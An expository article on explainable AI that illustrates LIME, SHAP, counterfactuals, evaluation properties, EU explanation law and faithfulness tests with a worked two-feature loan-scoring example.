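# Desirable properties of AI explanations: transparency, trust, bias detection and the problem of testing them

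## What explanation methods do and what people want from them

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples, and a large one may contain millions of fitted numbers. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why an input led to an output, so researchers call such a model a "black box". MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis, but a trained neural network has no such rules. An explanation method is a procedure that produces a human-readable account of a model's output or behaviour.

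Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. Researchers, users and lawmakers mainly want explanations to make models transparent, support trust in them and detect bias. How far an explanation can serve these purposes depends on its kind, and the differences are visible even in a very small model.

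### One applicant, several explanations

A hypothetical model scores loan applications on two yes/no inputs, steady income (I) and no arrears (A). A higher score means a better chance of repayment.

| | In arrears (A = 0) | No arrears (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income (I = 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Steady income (I = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A steady income adds 0.3 to the score of someone in arrears and 0.6 to the score of someone who isn't, so even in this example there is no single answer to how much income counts. The applicant discussed below has a steady income and no arrears, and she receives a score of 0.9. Her loan officer sees only the score and whatever explanation comes with it.

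A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, a widely known attribution method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is designed to work on any model without access to its internals. It makes altered copies of the input by switching features off and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few features, by minimising the weighted squared error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the original model, z runs over the copies, and the weight π(z) falls off exponentially with the squared distance between z and the original input.

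The loan model allows only four copies, including the applicant herself. If the weight halves with every feature that changes, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best fit is roughly g = 0.07 + 0.50·I + 0.30·A. The officer would see +0.50 for steady income and +0.30 for no arrears. The fit is close for this applicant (0.87 instead of 0.9) but poor for someone with neither feature (0.07 instead of 0.2), because a straight-line formula cannot represent the extra value that the two features have together. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a user can at least measure this misfit on the copies and see it next to the explanation.

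SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is designed to give features contributions that add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a base value. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the base value is usually either the model's average output or its output for a chosen reference input. If the reference is an applicant with neither feature, the two contributions must add up to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the base value is the average over four equally common types of applicant, 0.475, they must add up to 0.425. LIME's numbers add up to 0.80, which matches neither total. SHAP divides the total between the features by averaging each feature's effect over the orders in which the features could be added, a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division meets three conditions they considered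 desirable, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to value a missing feature.

For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is a copy of the picture that highlights the regions whose change would most affect the output. It shows where those regions are but not how the model uses them. If the lender's model read scanned payslips, a heatmap might highlight the line with the monthly salary, but the officer would still not know whether a larger figure raises or lowers the score. Rudin (2018) makes this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with a photograph of a dog, for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

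A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the invented case, the applicant would be told that their score would have been 0.3 without a steady income and 0.5 with arrears. Both statements are true of the model, and anyone who can run the model can check them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. Their example is an applicant who is refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted at £45,000. They look for the smallest change that produces a different result, but several changes may qualify. If the lender in the invented case approves scores of 0.6 and above, losing either feature would turn the approval into a refusal. With a cut-off of 0.4, only the loss of income would. Wachter and colleagues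 therefore often prefer to offer several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change.

Other methods explain a decision by showing similar cases. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a version for neural networks that compares the network's internal activations for the new case with those for known cases and returns the nearest ones. The officer would see earlier applicants with a steady income and no arrears. This form of explanation is familiar, since doctors also cite case studies to support their arguments, but the officer has to work out what the cases have in common. She may settle on something the model never used, such as the district where the applicants all live.

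An explanation can also be written text, such as "This applicant has a secure job and pays her bills on time, so the risk is low." Text like this is easier to read than a list of numbers, but the way it is produced can make it inaccurate. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, describes the strategy in words. Because the second model learns to produce what a person would write, its explanations may not match what the first model does.

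Finally, the officer could look at the model itself. The four scores fit into one formula, f = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.1·A + 0.3·I·A, whose last term is the bonus for having both features. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", which clearly applies to a model with two yes/no features.

### Explaining an output, explaining a model, reading a model

All but the last of these explanations concern one applicant. If LIME is run in the same way around someone with neither feature, the weights become 0.40 for income and 0.20 for no arrears instead of 0.50 and 0.30. Each pair correctly describes the model near one input, but an officer who took the first pair as a general rule of the lender's policy would be wrong about other applicants. An explanation of the whole model, such as the formula or a plot of scores against income, covers every case but becomes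 harder to understand as the model grows. As a compromise, Ribeiro and colleagues tried a procedure that picks a small set of representative cases and shows their individual explanations together. Most of the methods reviewed by Nauta and colleagues explain single outputs.

Some explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed for a model that is already trained. A readable model does not need one, because its builders kept it simple enough to follow directly. Rudin argues that only readable models are acceptable for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the black box, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows that it is wrong in one case out of ten cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case in front of her. This is a serious argument against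 a simplified stand-in for the whole model. It is weaker against the counterfactual above, which leaves out most of the model but is accurate in what it states.

The dispute is also about accuracy. Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that complex models often predict best on large datasets, so getting good predictions often means using a model that has to be explained post hoc. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data consist of meaningful features. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within one per cent of each other. She also says that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary American system that uses more than 130 factors. She grants deep learning a large advantage on photographs, but loan data look more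 like her cases. Readability also has limits, since twenty yes/no features already allow more than a million different applicants. Lipton observes that a huge linear model or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Transparency, trust and bias detection

Transparency means that a person can learn how the output came about. An engineer may want to see every calculation, while a loan applicant, according to Wachter and colleagues, wants to understand the decision, find grounds for contesting it, and know what to change next time. The applicant's wishes can conflict with the lender's. Lipton points out that a detailed explanation would show people how to improve their credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay.

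European law has moved in favour of applicants. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the law does require. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient. An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of other scores to check them against. The EU court, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the company must describe the procedure it "actually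 applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be suitable to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Trust means that a person relies on the system. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that something must be at stake. The loan officer trusts the score only if a wrong score could hurt her, for instance through a default. They also ask what the person trusts the system to do. An officer may rightly trust the model to predict repayment but have no reason to trust it to treat men and women alike.

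More trust is not better in itself. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's actual ability to do the job causes it. If the officer trusts the score because the screen looks professional, her trust is unwarranted, because it would survive even if someone made the model worse without her knowledge. The model may still be good, however, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate to the system without being warranted. The same reasoning applies to distrust, so an explanation that leads the officer to stop using a bad model has succeeded.

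Lipton questions why trust would require explanations. If trust is just confidence that the model performs well, a record of accurate predictions should be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that accuracy figures can mislead. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relied on it would score well in testing and fail on new patients, and a list of influential features with "patient ID" near the top would reveal the problem.

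The same list can also be used to detect bias, which means finding that the model uses a feature, or treats a group, in a way it should not. The feature need not be a sensitive one. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either topic. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with it.

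Unequal treatment of groups is harder to see. Suppose that among loan applicants without arrears, 80 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have a steady income. The model is not given anyone's sex, yet the men's average score is 0.78 and the women's 0.54. Steady income is a proxy here, a feature that carries some of the same information as a protected attribute (a trait on which decisions should not depend). A man and a woman with the same values for the two features receive the same score and the same LIME weights, so the gap is not visible in any single explanation. Someone has to compare the groups and decide whether steady income is a fair ground for lending.

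An explanation can also suggest that a model uses race when it does not. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a journalists' organisation that built a linear model of COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in model that uses race can imitate the scores of a system that never receives it. Rudin says only that COMPAS, whose workings are secret, may be such a system.

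### True of the model, useful to the person

The ProPublica case depends on whether an explanation is true of the model, which is a separate question from whether it helps anyone judge better. One can test an explanation's truth without users by switching off the applicant's income, running the model again, and checking whether the score falls to 0.3, the value given in the counterfactual. Usefulness is an effect on people, so testing it requires checking whether loan officers make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

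Whether an explanation is true and whether people can understand it are separate questions. The four-term formula describes the loan model exactly, but an applicant who cannot read formulas learns nothing from it. The sentence "both factors counted equally" is easy to understand but false, since losing the income would lower the applicant's score by 0.6 points and falling into arrears would lower it by 0.4. An officer who believes that sentence may still be right to approve this applicant, so a good decision would not be evidence that the explanation was true.

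Finding an explanation sensible settles neither question. If the officer sees "postcode: +0.4" and is appalled, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, as Nauta and colleagues point out, and she cannot tell which by inspecting the explanation. She has the same difficulty when the explanation looks sensible. Lipton warns that designers who tune explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading accounts. He compares them to admissions officers whose appeals to "leadership" or "originality" disguise discrimination. Even so, about a third of the papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues supported their method only with convincing-looking examples, and about a fifth tested it with users.

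## The proposed properties and how they depend on one another

Researchers have proposed many properties that a good explanation should have besides looking sensible, and several groups have collected them into lists.

### From loose criteria to the Co-12

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*, separated the properties of explanation methods from the properties of single explanations. A method's properties include its portability, meaning the range of models it works on, and the amount of computation it needs, while fidelity to the model and comprehensibility are properties of a single explanation. A lender needs both kinds of information, because a method that works on every model can still produce a bad explanation for one applicant.

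In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) turned such criteria into a form that developers can fill in for each method. The functional part covers the models, data and tasks that the method suits, and the operational part covers how people interact with it and what they need to know beforehand. The usability part covers what matters to the reader of an explanation. For example, it requires explanations to be actionable, since an applicant can do more with the advice to pay back a loan than with the news that a younger person would have been accepted. In the safety part, developers report whether explanations leak private data or help people cheat the model, and in the last part they report how the method has been validated. They should also state whether each entry describes the algorithm or the software, because software can lose properties that the algorithm has in theory.

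Nauta and colleagues merged the criteria they found in the literature into twelve properties, called the Co-12 after the first two letters of each name. Six concern the content of an explanation:

- Correctness: the explanation matches what the model does. This is faithfulness under another name.
- Completeness: how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.
- Consistency: identical inputs receive identical explanations.
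- Continuity: similar inputs receive similar explanations, provided that the model responds to them in nearly the same way.
- Contrastivity: the explanation shows why the model gave this output and not another.
- Covariate complexity: how hard the features in the explanation, and their interactions, are to understand. "Steady income" is easier than a sum of squared payments.

Three concern its presentation:

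- Compactness: how short the explanation is.
- Composition: its format and organisation, such as a table, a chart or a sentence.
- Confidence: whether it includes accurate information about how certain the output, or the explanation itself, is.

The remaining three concern the user:

- Context: how well the explanation suits the person's needs and expertise.
- Coherence: how well it agrees with what the person already knows and believes, which makes it plausible.
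- Controllability: whether the person can influence it, for example by requesting a different counterfactual.

These names mean different things in different lists. Sokol and Flach call a method "stable" if it always gives the same explanation for the same input, which Nauta and colleagues call consistency. Sokol and Flach's use of "consistent" includes giving similar explanations for similar inputs, which Nauta and colleagues call continuity. The meaning of "completeness" also varies, and Sokol and Flach use it for how far an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it. A claim that a method is "consistent" therefore means little without a definition or a test.

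### What each property contributes

The definitions of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties suggest the following links to transparency, trust and bias detection, though the paper does not draw these links itself. The last column draws on the automated tests Nauta and colleagues collected.

| Property | Transparency | Warranted trust | Bias detection | Testable without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
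| Correctness | The reasons shown are the model's own | Trust in the explanation has a real ground | A feature shown as influential really is | Yes: change features and watch the output |
| Completeness | Less of the model stays hidden | Fewer surprises in other cases | Less room for an unmentioned unfair rule | Yes: compare its predictions with the model's |
| Consistency | One account per case | The account does not depend on a lucky run | Differences come from the applicants, not from chance | Yes: repeat the run |
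| Continuity | Lessons carry over to similar cases | Past experience stays useful | Unequal treatment of similar people stands out | Yes: alter the input slightly |
| Contrastivity | Shows what separates two outcomes | Lets the user check the alternative | Can show that a sensitive feature changes the outcome | Yes: compare explanations of different outputs |
| Covariate complexity | Reasons in familiar terms | An expert can judge the reasons | A suspicious feature is easier to recognise | Partly: needs examples with labelled concepts |
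| Compactness | Quick to read | None by itself | Can hurt, if a proxy drops out | Yes: count the features |
| Composition | Content is easier to find | None by itself; polish may mislead | Can make groups easier to compare | Partly: measure the realism of generated images or text |
| Confidence | Marks the uncertain parts | Shows when to rely on the system less | Guards against hasty accusations | Yes: compare stated certainty with results |
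| Context | Answers the person's own question | Addresses the task at stake | Can supply group figures to an auditor | Partly: estimate costs or simulate users |
| Coherence | Easier to accept, whether true or false | Can raise trust without warrant | A surprise may prompt a check; agreement may hide bias | Partly: compare with answers people gave earlier |
| Controllability | Allows follow-up questions | Lets the user probe for errors | Lets an auditor vary sex or postcode | Barely: the main test uses people's feedback |

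Every property has some kind of automated test, but the test often covers only part of the property. For example, a program can count the features in an explanation, but the count doesn't show whether a loan officer finds the explanation short enough. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) goes further and rejects evaluating explanations for their intended users by comparing them with a dataset of known right answers, because an explanation's success also depends on the user and the setting.

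Researchers rarely test more than a few properties. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve conferences, found 606 candidates and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Of the 312 that introduced a new method, a third offered only examples, 58 per cent included measurements and 22 per cent ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field where the method would be used, so only about one in twenty of the 312 papers tested its method with such experts. Of the papers with measurements, 73 measured only one property, most often coherence. Coherence is a poor guide to whether trust is warranted, because a plausible explanation may still be false.

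In a newer count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower share. They searched a large literature database for papers on explainable AI from the past decade and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of 18,254, or 0.7 per cent. However, they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The 22 per cent in the older review amounts to nearly 70 papers from just twelve conferences, more than half the number Suh and colleagues found in the whole database. Their search probably missed many studies, so 0.7 per cent is best read as a minimum.

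On closer reading, they found that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that did use such phrases had no human evaluation of the explanation method. Of the 128 that had one, 13 did not report the number of participants. In many others, the researchers only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

### Whether trust presupposes faithfulness

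*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that many of the proposed properties depend on one another. Trust and accountability presuppose more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness, which means that small disturbances don't change the result much. The paper recommends drawing these dependencies, which a list doesn't show, as a graph with an arrow from each prerequisite to the properties that need it. Researchers can then check whether each property has a clear definition, a formal version, an algorithm that achieves it and a way to measure it. Faithfulness does well on these criteria, while understandability does badly because people discuss it widely but have no precise definition of it.

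The paper also distinguishes the goals by what they describe. Fairness is a property of the AI system, faithfulness is a property of the explanation method, trust is a state of a person, and accountability is an arrangement between institutions. A better explanation therefore cannot make a model fair. In the loan example, the gap between men's and women's average scores stays the same whatever explanations the lender gives.

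The loan model illustrates how accountability depends on faithfulness. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.6 and above, and refuses an applicant with a steady income who scores 0.5 because he is in arrears. He can hold the lender to account only if he can contest the refusal, and he can contest it on its merits only if he knows what caused it. According to a correct counterfactual, he would have scored 0.9 without the arrears, so he can check whether they are real or a clerical error. If a faulty method attributed the refusal to his income instead, he would send in payslips, a reviewer would confirm his income, and any clerical error would go uncorrected. Robustness matters for a similar reason. If the method attributed the refusal to the arrears on Monday and to his income on Tuesday, neither he nor the reviewer would know which to investigate.

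*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* describes its arrows as prerequisites "rather than strict logical or causal relations", and the dependence has clear exceptions. A professional-looking screen can produce trust even when the explanation is unfaithful, and a long and relevant record of correct predictions can justify trust without any explanation. A lender can also be accountable for its decisions by having a person decide every contested case afresh without looking at the score. The dependence is strict only where trust or accountability relies on the explanation. For example, an officer's trust in the score is unjustified if it is based on the reasons she sees and those are not the model's reasons.

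Another chain of dependencies in the paper is harder to accept. In its example of human oversight, the AI system's performance depends on its safety and security, which depend on its robustness, which depends on the robustness of the explanation method. But the loan model would produce the same four scores if nobody ever explained it. The last step makes more sense as a claim about knowledge. An overseer who relies on explanations to find out whether the model is robust needs those explanations to be robust too. *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a system having a property and a person being able to tell that it does. Explanations contribute directly only to the person's ability to tell, although a developer who learns of a fault can then repair it.

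*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* acknowledges that its graphs rest on expert judgement, that other experts might draw them differently, and that the graphs have not been tested empirically on a large scale. The healthcare review is more empirical because it codes the connections between properties that appear in user studies.

### Properties that conflict

Nauta and colleagues doubt that any method can score well on all twelve properties, and completeness and compactness clearly conflict. The four-term formula describes the loan model completely, but its last term, the bonus for having both features, is awkward to explain. If the lender drops that term and refits the rest, treating the four types of applicant as equally common, the best formula is 0.125 + 0.45·I + 0.25·A, which is off by 0.075 for every applicant. An even shorter explanation uses only income, giving an average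 score of 0.70 for people with a steady income and 0.25 for people without one, and is off by as much as 0.2.

How much this loss matters depends on the use. With a cut-off of 0.6, the formula without the last term gives the right decision for all four types, so an officer who cares only about approvals loses nothing by using it. The income-only explanation gets one type wrong, because it implies approval for people with a steady income who are in arrears. With a cut-off of 0.55, the formula without the last term would also wrongly approve these people, since it gives them 0.575 instead of 0.5. Fidelity usually means the share of cases in which explanation and model agree, so it depends on the cut-off as well as the explanation.

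Correctness can also conflict with coherence. Many officers would expect a clean payment record to help every applicant equally, and the middle formula matches that expectation by adding 0.25 for everyone without arrears. In the actual model, a clean record adds 0.1 for people without a steady income and 0.4 for people with one, so 0.25 is wrong for both groups. An officer who chooses between the two explanations by how sensible they look might well choose the wrong one.

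No general rule settles such conflicts. Sokol and Flach cite research that favours completeness over soundness (their word for correctness) when a designer has to choose, and other research that finds the choice depends on the application. Nauta and colleagues report a proposal to get the content right first, then simplify it for particular readers. This would let the lender keep the full formula and measure how much each simplification loses.

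### Who asks for what

Different readers also want different things from an explanation. Langer and colleagues distinguish developers, users, affected people, regulators and deployers, the organisations that put a system into use. For the loan model, a developer looking for faults would want the complete formula and the cases where it predicts badly. The loan officer, as the user, needs a short account of the applicant in front of her and a warning when the score is uncertain. The applicant wants to know what he can change or dispute, and a regulator needs figures for whole groups.

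The lender, as the deployer, wants to satisfy all of them and may also want to keep its model secret. Even simple explanations make it hard to do both. From her own score and two counterfactuals, the approved applicant knows three of the model's four possible scores. One more explanation, given to someone with neither feature, would reveal the last. A real model has far more combinations, but Sokol and Flach raise the same concern about how many explanations a person would need to copy or game a model. They suggest replacing exact thresholds with phrases such as "slightly more", which protects the lender but gives the applicant less to act on. They also expect a tool for certifying a system to reveal more than a tool for customers.

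### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled that this clause requires companies to describe the procedure they actually applied. The explanation must therefore be correct, in the sense used above, and it must also be concise and intelligible. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

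This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might argue that its loan officer makes the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 helps the lender and the loan officer by requiring the provider to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, an applicant significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.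 This right also covers decisions that a human officer makes with the system's help. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 13. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already in use before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender's existing model could remain exempt for years.

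It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement that Legal 500 describes covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so read literally, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the right concerns only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classes them as high-risk is in the postponed part. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems in general. If an applicant invokes Article 86 before then, the lender will probably dispute that it applies.

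Neither the two articles of the AI Act nor Article 15 of the data protection law prescribes a test of faithfulness. An applicant who suspects that the stated reasons did not determine the model's output would probably need an expert with access to the model, like the one the Austrian court appointed in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

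## Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches the model

An expert assessing an explanation would have to test its faithfulness, or whether it matches the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In one of the paper's examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, since she would act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

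A faithful explanation matches what the model does, which can mean its outputs or its internal computation. The lender could store the loan model as the four-term formula or as a table of four scores. Both programs give every applicant the same score, but only the formula uses multiplication, so an explanation that mentions multiplication would be true only of the formula. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that people could disagree about whether an explanation has to match the outputs or the computation. The eight criteria they analyse depend only on outputs, as do most of the tests below.

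### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

The officer who was appalled by "postcode: +0.4" could not tell whether the model or the explanation method was at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle this, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct. If a model approves a loan for a foolish reason, a faithful explanation will show that reason, but comparing it with an expert's reasons would count it as an error.

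In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. Some explanation methods produced heatmaps that looked very similar to this output. A heatmap that neatly outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the photograph and contain no information about the network.

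An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make fewer mistakes by accepting outputs with sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the rest, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its output. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model, its inputs or its training data and observing what happens.

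### Deleting and inserting features

A common test of a feature attribution needs only the model, an input and the attribution's ranking of the features. It removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the model again after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) traces this procedure to a 2015 paper on black-and-white images. Later work extended it to colour images.

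For the approved loan applicant, LIME ranks steady income (+0.50) above the absence of arrears (+0.30). Removing steady income first lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.3, and then removing the absence of arrears lowers it to 0.2. In the opposite order, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. A standard summary is the area over the perturbation curve, AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], where L is the total number of removals, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L. LIME passes this test because its order has an AOPC of (0.6 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.43, higher than the opposite order's (0.4 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.37.

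In insertion, the tester instead starts from an input without any of the features and restores them in order of rank, expecting the output to rise quickly. Restoring the income first takes the score from 0.2 to 0.5, while restoring the clean record first takes it only to 0.3.

Two related measures apply to explanations that only select features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, so lower is better. An explanation that names only the applicant's income has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4. One that names only the clean record has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.6, so income does better on both measures.

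These calculations are easy because a yes/no feature has only one alternative, whereas a pixel has many, so the tester has to choose a replacement. When Tomsett and colleagues switched from the average colour to random colours, the ranking of the explanation methods changed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement. Some explanation methods also work much like the test. LIME switches features off to build its explanation, so it has an advantage in a test that does the same. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that such a test may mainly measure how similar the method is to the test.

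Recent work also tests faithfulness inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores partly predicted which features mattered most, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but did not reliably predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

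### Removing features and retraining

A more serious objection to deletion is that a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may collapse even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was still there, so the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar inputs.

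ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an explanation method that ranks the pixels of every picture in the training and test data. Researchers replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent, then train new networks from scratch on the altered data and measure their accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing these pixels should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

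Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Three methods did worse than random removal and no better than an edge detector: gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel; integrated gradients, which add up these responses along a path from a reference input to the photograph; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradient maps from many noisy copies of a photograph, did far better than random removal, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages such maps, did not.

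The researchers also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless features, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

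But the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose that loan applicants with a steady income also tend to have savings, and the lender's model uses only income. If the tester removes income, a retrained model can use savings instead and predict almost as well, so the test would wrongly suggest that income had not mattered. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that features can be redundant and remove increasing shares of the input, expecting accuracy to fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. In the loan example, that fall would show that income and savings together carry the information, but not which of them the original model used.

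The shape of the removed region may also help the retrained network classify the image. If a heatmap traces a bird's outline exactly, the grey pixels that replace the bird still form its shape. Even without this problem, ROAR could not show whether an individual applicant's explanation is faithful, because it evaluates a method over a whole dataset.

Another option is to train the original model on inputs with missing features. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EXCODER*, convert measurements over time into sequences of symbols and train their classifier with some symbols replaced by an "unknown" symbol. They can later delete a symbol by replacing it with "unknown", without retraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. The attribution must predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated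 tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in this way. Preparing a model like this requires control over its training, which an outside auditor rarely has. Hahn and colleagues also replace symbols with a probability of only 10 or 15 per cent, which may not prepare a model for inputs that are almost entirely missing.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues ran a more basic test of whether a heatmap depends on the trained model at all. They replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. After each step, they recomputed the heatmap and measured its similarity to the original, for example by correlating pixel ranks. Since a random network has learned nothing, its heatmap should look different. An equivalent test for the loan model would fill the table with random scores and check that LIME's numbers change.

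A second version of the test compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The latter could only memorise its examples, so a method that explains what a network has learned should produce different heatmaps for the two.

Gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed, and its heatmaps barely changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values in its heatmaps were scrambled almost immediately, but a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the tests cannot help debug a model.

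Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images used. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, the correct heatmap highlights the digit, but a random network's heatmap may do so too. They therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of categories. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because the trained network's heatmaps covered only the relevant photograph, while the untrained network's covered both. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example heatmaps, but they knew which photograph should be highlighted.

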